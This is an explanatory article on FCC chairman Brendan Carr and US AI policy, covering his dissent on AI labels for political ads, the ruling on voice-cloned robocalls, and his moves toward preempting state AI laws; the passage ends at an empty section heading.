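# Brendan Carr on AI rules, free speech and overriding state AI laws

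## Brendan Carr, the FCC and the powers at issue

Brendan Carr is an American communications lawyer and a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, television, telephone, satellite and cable. He joined the commission in 2017 and has chaired it since January 2025. The FCC has no general mandate over artificial intelligence. Its powers come from the Communications Act, a 1934 law that Congress has amended many times, though not with AI in mind. Carr matters to AI policy because of two disputes over how far those powers extend. In 2024 he dissented from an FCC plan to label AI-generated content in political ads, and from 2025 he explored whether the agency could override state AI laws.

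### Career

Carr has spent almost his whole working life in telecommunications law. According to his 2023 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he started in 2005 at Wiley Rein, a Washington law firm, and took a year out to clerk for a federal appeals judge. In June 2012 he moved to the FCC as a staff lawyer, and in February 2014 he became legal adviser to Ajit Pai, then one of its Republican commissioners. When Pai became chairman in January 2017, Carr became general counsel, in charge of about 70 people who review nearly every major FCC action and defend the agency in court. He took a commissioner's seat that August.

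Donald Trump made Carr chairman on January 20, 2025. The Senate had already confirmed him three times, on nominations from both Trump and Joe Biden, according to his law school, Catholic Law (2025). All three confirmations were unanimous, according to Fortune's *Brendan Carr, the FCC chair taking the fight to Jimmy Kimmel* (2025).

The questionnaire lists a trade magazine article called "How Federal Preemption Helps Tower Owners", which Carr wrote in 2006, a year out of law school. Preemption means federal law overriding state law, so his interest in the subject is about as old as his career. When the committee asked him to name the three biggest challenges facing the FCC, he chose affordable internet access, American leadership in wireless, and secure networks, but not AI.

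### How the FCC makes decisions

Five commissioners run the FCC when every seat is full. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In *Federal Communications Commission*, his chapter for the conservative policy plan Project 2025, Carr described how much of the agency's power the chairman holds. The president picks the chairman from among the commissioners with a letter of a sentence or two, and the Senate holds no separate vote. The chairman decides what the commissioners vote on and when.

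The chairman cannot adopt a major rule alone. The commission often begins with a notice of inquiry, in which it asks questions without proposing anything. It then issues a notice of proposed rulemaking, which sets out possible rules and invites public comment but has no binding effect. Only an order, which a majority must approve, creates legal duties. The commission can also issue a declaratory ruling, which states what it takes an existing law to mean. A commissioner who loses a vote may publish a dissent. It has no legal force, but anyone challenging the decision in a federal appeals court can use its arguments, and it shows what the dissenter might do with a majority.

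The agency can also fine companies that break its rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the claim that these fines violate the right to a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

In November 2026 Carr had a thin majority of two Republicans to one Democrat, Anna Gomez, whose term had already expired. The FCC needs three members for a quorum, so it could not do business without her, according to *Senator Questions Carr's Future at FCC* (Butts, 2026). Trump had nominated Danielle Thumann Severs, a former adviser to Carr, for one of the vacant seats. Carr was still chairman on November 19, when he defended Severs against a Democratic senator's accusation that she had misled Congress, according to *Carr Defends GOP FCC Nominee, Paramount-Skydance Review* (Neenan, 2026).

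The FCC has also become less independent of the White House. Carr's chapter called the FCC an independent agency, and an endnote added that most people expected the courts to limit a president's power to fire commissioners, even though the Communications Act does not expressly protect them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the members of such agencies, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling ended the protection that *Humphrey's Executor*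 had given commissioners for 91 years, so a commissioner who resists the president on AI or any other issue now risks dismissal.

### The powers that matter for AI

**Broadcast licenses.** Every radio or television station in the United States needs an FCC license, which the FCC may grant or renew only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. As chairman, Carr has invoked the public-interest standard in his disputes with broadcasters. The FCC licenses individual stations, but not the national networks that supply their programs, websites, streaming services or AI companies. The Communications Act also forbids the FCC to censor what stations air.

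**Candidate ads.** A station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate must offer rivals the same opportunity, and it may not censor what a candidate broadcasts. Stations must disclose who paid for an ad and keep public records of the political time they sell. These duties concern access, price and sponsorship, and do not give the FCC authority to judge whether an ad is true. A separate agency, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), administers campaign finance law.

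**Robocalls.** The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 bans most calls to cellphones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the person called has agreed beforehand. The FCC writes the rules that implement the law, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Congress had recorded sales pitches in mind, but the words "artificial voice" could be read to cover cloned voices too.

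Congress added **Section 253** to the Communications Act in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. It bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. States can still protect public safety and consumers, among other things, as long as they treat competitors alike. If a state or local rule violates the ban, the FCC must preempt it after giving notice and taking public comment.

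Preemption rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can override state rules itself or give an agency the power to do so, and an agency without that power cannot preempt state law. In 2018, for example, Carr led the FCC's work to limit what cities charge wireless companies for antennas on lampposts. The FCC treated charges high enough to make a company give up on building in a city as an effective prohibition under Section 253, and limited them to roughly what the antennas cost the city.

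The FCC has broad powers over "telecommunications services" and few over "information services", which the Communications Act treats as separate categories. A telecommunications service carries the customer's own information from one place to another without changing it. The standard example is an ordinary phone call. An information service lets customers create, store, process or retrieve information. Email is one example, since the provider stores and sorts messages. A chatbot that writes text on request looks much more like email than like a phone call.

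The FCC used to have some room to settle such questions in its own favor, because for forty years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it was responsible for. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

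The FCC lost a major rule within months of the decision. In 2024 the commission had classed broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could stop internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, held that broadband is an information service and threw out the rule, which Carr had voted against. The same test now applies to any order he might want to adopt.

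### The Project 2025 chapter

Carr's Project 2025 chapter is the fullest statement of what he wanted from the FCC before he ran it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, led the project and in 2023 published a book of its proposals for the next conservative president. Carr told the Senate committee that he had contributed in a personal capacity. Fruits (2024) recalled in *What Project 2025 Can Tell Us About Brendan Carr's FCC Priorities* that Trump had disavowed the project. Trump then chose Carr to lead the FCC.

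Carr put "Reining in Big Tech" first among four goals. His main target was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Under paragraph (c)(1), a platform does not count as the publisher of other people's material, so someone defamed in a Facebook comment can sue the commenter but not Facebook. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a platform that removes material it finds objectionable, if it acts in good faith. Courts have often applied (c)(1), the stronger protection, to removals as well. Carr wanted the FCC to issue an order limiting (c)(1) to material that a platform leaves up. A user whose posts were removed could then sue, and the platform's defense would depend on having acted in good faith.

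Carr also proposed requiring platforms to publish specific terms of service, follow them, and offer a way to appeal takedowns. Congress would bar platforms from discriminating against core political viewpoints. Large technology companies would pay into the Universal Service Fund, a subsidy program of roughly $9 billion a year that telephone customers finance through their bills. Carr called the existing arrangement the "regulatory equivalent of taxing horseshoes to pay for highways". He acknowledged that some contributors to the chapter opposed any regulation of content moderation, arguing that a private company has a First Amendment right to decide what it hosts.

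Supreme Court decisions have since undercut two of the legal arguments for this program. Carr argued that the FCC may interpret Section 230 because it is part of the Communications Act, and that an FCC order would "remind courts" how its parts fit together. After *Loper Bright*, courts do not have to defer to the FCC's interpretation. Carr also pointed to a Texas law against viewpoint discrimination by social media companies, which an appeals court had upheld in 2022. In July 2024, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and a majority reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show in its main feed are protected speech. Olivier Sylvain, a scholar of administrative law, told the Columbia Journalism Review that an agency also has to explain such a change of position.

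On China, Carr proposed a ban on TikTok if the Biden administration failed to act, more frequent updates to the FCC's list of equipment that threatens national security, and about $3 billion more to remove Huawei and ZTE gear from American networks.

The chapter's only proposal on AI is the last of seven items on national security. Carr wrote that the Chinese Communist Party aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use the technology for authoritarian control. He argued that American companies were helping, often unknowingly, by improving Chinese firms' datasets and selling Beijing access to powerful cloud computing. He called on the next administration, not the FCC, for a comprehensive plan to stop this. He wrote nothing about AI in elections, domestic AI rules or state AI laws. Little can be inferred from that omission, since he finished the chapter in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's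 release.

Carr counted the FCC's preemption of local siting and permitting laws among its successes from 2017 to 2020, and he wanted similar limits on fees and delays for wired networks. He credited the earlier reforms with raising the number of new cell sites to more than 46,000 in 2019, sixty-five times the 2016 figure. Wireless companies were starting to build 5G networks in those years anyway, so the reforms probably do not explain the whole increase.

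### The "censorship cartel"

After the 2024 election, Carr began campaigning on the chapter's complaint about technology companies. On November 13, four days before Trump named him the next chairman, Carr (2024) wrote to the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. He accused their companies of belonging to a "censorship cartel" with advertisers, fact-checkers and the Biden administration, and said it "must be completely dismantled". The Washington Times (2024) reported that by November 25 he was calling this his top priority.

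Most of the letter concerned NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its ratings to advertisers and others. Carr alleged that it had scored Chinese state propaganda above some American publications and penalized sites for reporting on the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He asked the four companies to list, by December 10, every product that used NewsGuard or let customers use it, along with the fact-checkers and advertising agencies they worked with. Carr mentioned AI once, when he remarked that NewsGuard also offers products for AI systems.

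In the letter, which was a request and not an order, Carr warned the companies that Section 230 protects them only when they act "in good faith", and questioned whether relying on NewsGuard would qualify. This overstated the law, because the good-faith condition appears only in paragraph (c)(2). The condition would apply to every removal only if the FCC or the courts adopted the narrow reading of (c)(1) that Carr had proposed in his chapter, and neither had.

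NewsGuard answered that "every statement in the letter about NewsGuard is false", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fact-Checking Group Rebuts FCC's Carr Over 'False Reports'* (2024). Some of the criticism came from the right. *The New FCC Chairman's Agenda Contradicts Conservative Principles*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called Carr's plans a threat to free speech, free markets and limited government.

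Carr and his critics disagree about who threatens free speech. Carr's letter treats large companies as censors and the government as the body that restores people's rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Group Letter to FCC Chairman Carr* (March 2025) replied that the First Amendment protects speech from government coercion. It argues that an official who threatens a company's legal protection because it works with NewsGuard is "more censorial" than NewsGuard itself.

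## AI in election calls and political ads, 2024 to 2026

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. It urged them to skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The FCC, then under a Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, spent much of that year deciding what to do about AI in elections. Carr voted with her on AI in phone calls but against her on AI in political ads, mainly, he said, because of what Congress had authorized the agency to do.

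### Calls in AI voices

On February 8, 2024, the FCC released a declaratory ruling that the TCPA's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voice cloning. According to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not speaking", so the caller needs the recipient's consent, as with a recording. Twenty-six state attorneys general had urged the FCC to read the law this way, and no commenter objected. The commissioners adopted the ruling unanimously, according to the FCC, so Carr voted for it, though he published no separate statement.

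Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, welcomed the ruling but warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that the TCPA only partly covers election calls. The law requires consent for recorded calls to cellphones, whether commercial or political, but generally not for noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines.

Carr also voted for the proposed fine against Kramer, and called illegal robocalls an "unquestionable scourge" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (May 2024). He was more cautious about Lingo Telecom, the phone company that Kramer had used. The FCC accused Lingo of misapplying a system in which phone companies vouch for the numbers their customers call from. Carr warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning punishing a company under a standard that isn't in the existing rules. That September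 the commission fined Kramer $6 million, with only Carr's fellow Republican Nathan Simington dissenting, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The fine was based on a law against deceptive caller ID, not on the new reading of the TCPA.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed disclosure rules for AI calls, in a document with the same title as the February ruling. Callers asking for consent would have to say that it might cover AI-generated calls, and they would have to disclose any AI voice at the start of each call. Carr voted for this too. He wrote that he did not believe in "no regulation" of AI but saw "a risk of overdoing it early on". His general principles were that regulators should not act on speculative harms, should not write AI-specific rules for problems that also exist without AI, and should support American innovation. He was comfortable with the proposal because it mostly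 implemented an existing statute and because Rosenworcel had changed it to meet some of his concerns. By November, industry groups were telling the FCC that it needed no new rules, according to Communications Daily's *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024).

### The plan to label political ads

No federal statute mentions AI in broadcast political ads. On July 25, 2024, the commission released a notice of proposed rulemaking on the subject, which it had approved by three votes to two, according to the National Law Review. Carr and Simington dissented.

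Under the plan published in the Federal Register (2024), a radio or television station that agreed to run a political ad would have to ask the buyer whether it contained AI-generated content. If so, the station would have to announce just before or during the ad that it "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence". A television station could instead show those words on screen for at least four seconds. The station, whether radio or television, would also have to put a notice in its online file of political ads. The same duties would apply to cable operators, satellite television and satellite radio for programming under their own control.

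The plan covered ads for federal and state candidates and ads about political issues, but it banned nothing. The FCC listed benefits of AI in campaigning, such as cheap production for poorly funded candidates and messages in several languages. It was worried about deepfakes, meaning realistic images or recordings of things that never happened, but its proposed definition of AI-generated content was much broader. The definition covered any picture, sound or video clip that showed a person, event or situation and was made with "computational technology" or another machine-based system, including AI-generated human voices and actors.

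In her statement on the August call proposal, Rosenworcel wrote that voters have "a right to know" if a campaign uses AI to create an ad. She treated labeling as a matter of transparency and left viewers to judge the ad for themselves.

### Carr's dissent

Carr's first legal objection in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) was that the subject belonged to the FEC. Congress gave that agency exclusive authority over the main campaign finance statute, including its disclosure rules for political ads on television and radio. Carr relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 federal appeals court ruling that the Postal Service could not impose its own disclaimers on political fundraising letters. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, had told the FCC that its plan would invade the FEC's jurisdiction and "sow chaos" among campaigns.

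This argument applies to only part of the plan, because the FEC oversees federal elections and has no authority over ads in races for governor or state legislature. Carr also accepted that the FCC can make stations disclose who paid for a political ad, so both agencies already regulate political ads to some extent.

FEC commissioners were also divided. Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, had written to the FCC in support of the two agencies taking complementary roles. Carr cited her letter against the plan, complaining that the FCC had not asked the public how to do that. The FCC had written that its proposals would "complement, not replace" the FEC's work, since the FEC was considering deliberate deception by federal candidates, while an FCC label would apply to any AI content, deceptive or not. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the FCC ignored the FEC, but it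 does not address Carr's narrower complaint about not asking the public.

Carr also argued that Congress had ruled out a larger role for the FCC in candidate ads by giving it powers only over access, records and sponsorship. He said the FCC could not avoid that limit by invoking its general power to make rules in the public interest. The FCC relied mainly on that general power, and cited its rules on misleading on-air contests as a precedent. But it also asked commenters whether it had the authority at all, and conceded that the general power does not extend to cable operators. As Carr noted, after *Loper Bright* no court would defer to its answer. His argument about the FCC's authority would probably have been his best in court, though it is in tension with his later interest in using the FCC against state AI laws.

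Carr also pointed to a 2022 appeals court decision that the FCC cannot make broadcasters investigate whether a sponsor's disclosure is true. The plan mostly stayed within that limit, because a station only had to ask the buyer and could rely on the answer. However, the FCC also asked what a station should do if a "credible third party" reported AI content that the buyer had not disclosed. Carr asked who would count as credible, which the FCC had not said, and predicted that partisans would file large numbers of complaints to burden their opponents' ads. His worry was fair, and the FCC could have resolved it by dropping the idea.

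Another objection concerned the duty to air candidates' ads. Because stations may not censor candidates, Carr asked how the FCC could penalize a station for airing a candidate's ad without the required label. If a candidate refuses to say whether an ad uses AI, the station cannot reject the ad and may not know whether to label it. The FCC had seen at least part of this problem and asked whether a station that got no reply should be considered to have done its duty. Saying so in the final rule would have removed most of the conflict. The plan did not call for stations to turn ads away.

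Carr's most quoted charge was that the FCC's theory would let it "operate as the nation's speech police". He objected to the agency's reasoning more than to the label itself. The FCC had justified its plan by citing a 1960 policy statement that tells broadcasters to take "all reasonable measures to eliminate any false, misleading, or deceptive matter". Carr argued that an agency able to enforce that standard could police almost anything on the air and take away the license of a station that disobeyed. "Why stop at AI? Why stop at political ads?" he wrote. The FCC replied that it sought only disclosure, which restricts speech less than a ban does. That is true of the label, but the FCC did not explain what would limit the underlying power.

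The definition was easier to criticize. Carr observed that nearly every modern ad uses "computational technology" to depict something, and that a cropped image or a cleaned-up voice recording could lead to complaints. Lawyers would tell clients to label everything, and viewers would not know which part of an ad was artificial. The FCC called its definition "straightforward and simple to apply", which is hard to accept. It could have limited the label to realistic depictions of things that did not happen. Still, Carr was less demanding two weeks later, when he voted for the proposal on AI calls. Its definition also relied on "computational technology" and covered texts as well as voices, though the TCPA limited it to calls and messages that the FCC already regulated.

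Carr was also right that **the label would have been missing online**. The FCC has no power over ads on streaming services and social media, so the same ad would carry a warning on television and none on YouTube. Viewers might take the missing label as a sign that the online version was real. The FCC answered only part of this point, saying that state laws on AI in campaign ads varied and that its rule would give stations a single standard. Carr did not propose to abolish sponsorship rules, which also treat broadcast and online ads differently, but a missing sponsor's name is less likely than a missing AI label to mislead viewers about whether the pictures are genuine.

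Carr's last major objection was timing. Comments were due on September 4 and replies on September 19, the month in which some states begin early voting, and he said the FCC meant to finish before Election Day. He called this "a recipe for chaos" and linked the plan to the Democratic National Committee, which had endorsed a similar petition at the FEC. That link has little bearing on the plan's merits, but the schedule was a real problem because even a quick rule would have reached stations after some people had voted. This was an argument for waiting until 2025, but not for abandoning the plan.

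### Neither agency wrote a rule

The FCC did not adopt the labels before the election. Carr took over as chairman in January 2025, and the plan went no further.

In September 2024, the FEC (2024) also declined to start a rulemaking on AI, saying it would apply the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to new technologies case by case. That ban covers candidates and their agents who deceive voters about whom they speak for, so it is much narrower than a general labeling requirement. Lisa Gilbert, co-president of Public Citizen, which had petitioned for the rule, called the decision "spineless and shameful" (Common Dreams, *FEC inaction betrays its mission leaves elections vulnerable*).

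Carr had argued that the FCC should hold back partly because the FEC was "actively considering" the same issues. Within two months, the FEC had declined to make new rules. That did not weaken his legal argument that the FCC lacked authority, since an agency does not gain power when another declines to use its own. But leaving the matter to the FEC meant that no federal agency required AI labels on political ads.

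### Political calls without consent

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked the FCC to exempt political calls to cellphones from the rule requiring prior consent for recorded or AI-generated voices. The exemption would cover all noncommercial political callers, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to landlines: no more than three calls from the same caller to a number in 30 days, an automatic way to opt out, and a do-not-call list kept by each caller. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient.

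The three-call limit applies to each caller separately, so a voter in a close race could get three calls a month from every campaign, party and outside group with an interest in the result.

The Club for Growth argued that the TCPA rules "chill important political speech". It pointed out that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, and asked it to exempt political calls too. It also said AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages. The FCC can grant such exemptions as long as it limits who may call, whom they may call and how often.

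The claim that free speech requires one is weaker. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on robocalls to cellphones because it made an exception for collecting government debts. The justices struck down the exception and kept the ban.

Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, warned of "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the AP that the change could weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. The petition asked the FCC to waive only the consent requirement, and other laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, so a repeat of the fake Biden call would remain illegal. But the consent rule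 is easier to enforce, because it doesn't require proof that a message was false or that the caller meant to deceive.

FCC staff asked for public comment on the waiver petition on September 4, a routine step that does not show which way Carr leaned (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026). Replies were due on October 19, and the petition was still pending the next day, two weeks before the midterm elections. The FCC did not answer the AP's request for comment.

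Carr's earlier statements could support either granting or denying the Club for Growth's request. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (April 2026), he called fighting illegal robocalls the FCC's "top consumer protection priority", but an exemption would make these calls legal. In his dissent from the 2024 plan, he favored leaving political speech alone and condemned changing the rules shortly before an election. Gomez made much the same complaint about the Club for Growth's timetable. Unlike the 2024 plan, however, the 2026 request would remove a burden on political speakers rather than add one.

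### Free speech and broadcast licenses

Carr's treatment of broadcasters as chairman has been harder to reconcile with his dissent. Within days of his becoming chairman in January 2025, the FCC revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations over their coverage of the 2024 campaign. That September, Carr criticized the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He told the podcaster Benny Johnson that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and ABC suspended Kimmel's show for several days. Ted Cruz, one of four Republican senators whose letter Carr had cited in his dissent, compared Carr's comment to a mobster's threat.

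Carr later opened a review of the licenses of several ABC-owned stations, years ahead of schedule. ABC sued, arguing that the review was unconstitutional and that the FCC was retaliating for programming Trump disliked, ABC News reported.

Carr argues in his defense that broadcasters differ from other speakers because they hold federal licenses to use the public airwaves and must, in return, operate in the public interest. He regards enforcing that obligation as the FCC's job. The law gives his position some support. The Communications Act contains the public-interest standard, and the special protection for candidates' ads, on which his dissent partly relied, does not extend to a late-night show.

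But in his dissent Carr also attacked the FCC for claiming a power over misleading content that had no clear limit and was backed by the threat of losing a license. The same objection applies to his own use of the public-interest standard. If that standard allows the FCC to threaten action over a comedian's monologue, it seems to also allow the FCC to require a four-second label on a political ad.

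## Carr's case for overriding state AI laws, 2025

In 2024 Carr argued that the FCC lacked the authority to require labels on AI-generated political ads, but by July 2025 he was saying that it might have the authority to override state AI laws. Section 253 bars states from effectively prohibiting telecommunications service, and Carr wondered whether some AI laws did so indirectly. The White House wanted to override state AI laws for other reasons, and in December it gave the FCC a different task from the one Carr had described.

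### The Build America agenda

Carr launched his main program as chairman in *A Build Agenda for America* (2025), a July 2 speech to tower workers in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. He promised faster construction of high-speed networks, more airwaves for wireless companies, help for the space industry, tighter network security and a stronger telecom workforce. Much of the program was deregulation. In a proceeding called "Delete, Delete, Delete", the FCC was asking the public which of its rules to scrap. It had removed about 77 cable rules or requirements the week before, and Carr planned to delete another 40 that month.

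The FCC can repeal its own rules, but many of the obstacles Carr complained about were state and local. He said that building still took too long and cost too much in many places, and promised a "fresh look" at Sections 253 and 332 of the Communications Act. Section 332 covers mobile services and limits local control over where antennas go. The FCC had used both sections in its 2018 rules on small wireless antennas.

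In the speech, Carr said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in "the race for critical technologies like 5G, 6G, and AI", and that these industries needed heavy investment in networks because data traffic was rising steeply. He did not yet criticize how states regulated AI.

A year later, Carr claimed in an FCC statement (2026) that "speeds are up, prices are down". The agenda cannot be the only reason for lower prices, since Carr said in his launch speech that home internet prices had already fallen 3.1 percent over the year to May 2025.

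### The AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, called for the FCC to lead a review of whether state AI laws "interfere with the agency's ability" to do its job under the Communications Act, as quoted in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*. It also proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while recognizing states' right to pass "prudent laws", according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws only weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025). An FCC review offered a way to pursue part of the same goal without a new law.

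Carr welcomed the plan in general terms the same day. The FCC's press release, *Carr Applauds President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), highlighted the review of state laws, but his own statement in it mentioned only American leadership in AI and his support for "these national priorities".

Carr gave more detail at a press conference on July 24, saying that a team run mainly from the FCC's Office of General Counsel would examine the agency's power to preempt state laws with "an open mind", according to Communications Daily's *Carr: FCC Looking at Preemption Authority for Role in White House AI Plan*. He said the aim was to find "barriers that may be in the way of the buildout of AI infrastructure". Asked about preemption, he said "it's possible" and pointed to Sections 253 and 332, according to PYMNTS's *FCC Signals Possible Preemption of State AI Laws, Citing Communications Act Authority*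 (2025), which relied on Politico's reporting.

"AI infrastructure" could mean the data centers that run AI models or the networks that connect them to users. Trump had signed an order to speed up data center construction the day before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviewing State AI Laws Under White House Plan* (2025). The FCC's powers concern the networks. A rule about how a company builds or uses an AI model regulates neither data centers nor networks, so Carr's argument depends on showing that such a rule can obstruct them.

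### California and New York

Carr took the idea further on September 16 at Politico's AI and Tech Summit in Washington. "We do have some authorities under Section 253 of the Communications Act," he said, explaining that the FCC could step in if a state or local law was blocking "modern infrastructure". He announced that the agency would look for "laws on AI regulation that inhibit infrastructure build investment" as part of an inquiry it would consider at the end of the month. These quotations come from Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* (2025), whose reporter described Carr's targets as "California- and New York-style AI rules". Carr himself named both states when the interviewer asked which ones he might look at, according to Council's SFGATE article *California's control over tech is scaring Republicans* (2025).

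"Modern infrastructure" is a looser test than the one in Section 253, which protects "telecommunications service". Carr's complaint about California was about the state's past telecommunications regulation, which he called "heavy-handed" and "harmful for investment", as Council reported. Neither article quotes him criticizing a particular AI law. The main California AI bill awaiting the governor's signature was SB 53, which required the most advanced AI developers to report on their safety practices, assess their models' most dangerous risks and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. It is hard to see how such a law would stop anyone from laying cable.

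In the same interview, Carr acknowledged that the FCC's authority "declines when you get to social media", apart from whatever it could do under Section 230.

Carr returned to state AI laws at the end of September at the SCTE TechExpo, a cable industry conference in Washington. He said he was exploring whether the FCC could block "heavy handed" state laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. He suggested there might be "a portion of AI services that may be too heavily regulated" by states and cities, and that the FCC might help to "streamline" the rules. This was broader than his claim at the summit two weeks earlier, when he had talked about AI laws that discourage investment in networks. Now he seemed to see the burden on AI services themselves as part of the problem. He still hedged about both what the FCC would find and what it could do. The other Republican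 commissioner, Olivia Trusty, said she was "also open" to examining whether state AI laws interfered with the FCC's work.

### The September 30 notices

The FCC formally took up the idea on September 30, 2025, when it adopted *Build America* (2025), a notice of inquiry on wireline networks, which run over fiber and other cables. Nearly all of the notice concerns permits. The FCC asked how long cities take to let companies dig up streets, how much they charge, and what else they demand in return. Companies had complained that they had to install surveillance cameras for the police or repave whole blocks after making a small cut in the road.

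The FCC raised AI laws in one question, near the end. It asked whether it should consider if "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications service. Its only explanation was that AI was beginning to play a bigger role in providing communications services.

The notice does not propose a rule, define AI or name any AI law, let alone one that had kept a company from providing service. It invites companies to identify specific state and local laws of any kind that the FCC might preempt on its own initiative. They would have to explain how each law prohibits service and why the exceptions in Section 253, such as the one for consumer protection, do not apply. The inquiry itself changed nothing, but the answers could support later action against states and cities, as the League of Minnesota Cities' *FCC Launches Inquiry on Local Authority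 Over Wireline Broadband Deployments* warned.

Carr's own statement on the inquiry described a crew laying fiber in Malvern, Arkansas, and the permits such crews need before starting work. It did not mention AI. Gomez, his Democratic colleague, raised AI in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), where she welcomed the inquiry but warned against pursuing "a failed congressional effort".

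The FCC asked about AI at greater length in a companion document on wireless networks, issued the same day. This was a notice of proposed rulemaking, a step closer to a binding rule, though the FCC only asked questions about AI in it. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, the FCC requested examples of state rules that limit wireless companies' use of AI tools to improve their service, especially rules that were "overly broad and difficult to implement". HWG, a Washington law firm, reported in its *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025) that the FCC also asked commenters to "provide legal theories on how the Commission has authority" to preempt such rules.

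The wireless questions contain a more plausible version of Carr's argument. If a state restricted automated decisions so broadly that a phone company had to stop using AI to route traffic or predict equipment failures, the state would be interfering fairly directly with a telecommunications service. But this reasoning could apply only to laws that affect how carriers run their networks, not to the duties that a law like SB 53 places on AI developers. The request for legal theories also suggests that the FCC had not settled on one.

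### Executive Order 14365

In November, Politico obtained a draft executive order aimed at state AI laws. The draft already directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, according to Miller (2025) in *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil*, an issue of Politico's technology newsletter. Trump signed the final version on December 11 as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

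The FCC's part depends on the Commerce Department acting first. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws. Within 90 days of that publication, the FCC chairman must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. If Commerce used all of its time, the FCC would have until June 9. The chairman must consult the president's special advisor for AI and crypto, who at the time was the venture capitalist David Sacks. Some news reports counted the FCC's 90 days from the signing of the order, but Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), a law firm's analysis, gives the correct sequence.

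In the summer and fall, Carr had talked about clearing away state laws that obstruct networks, which the FCC could do under Section 253 without writing any AI rules of its own. Under the order, he would instead consider a federal rule on what AI developers must report, which would displace conflicting state rules. Such a rule would bear directly on laws like SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed in September. The order required the FCC only to open a proceeding, not to adopt a rule.

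Carr welcomed the assignment on December 12, posting on X that the FCC would open the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). In a statement quoted in Radio Ink's *FCC Chair Praises Trump Order On National AI Standards*, he said the order targeted excessive state rules that would hold the country back and "insert ideological bias into AI models".

Carr was more guarded at a Senate hearing on December 17. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called the order "dangerous and likely illegal" and asked whether the power to override state AI laws belonged to Congress or to Trump and his agencies. Carr did not say which, replying, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). He had also promised "an open mind" in July, but by December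 he had publicly praised the policy he was supposed to be weighing. At the hearing, he also suggested that the FCC is not an independent agency and would not deny that Trump was his boss.

### Carr's reasons and the White House's

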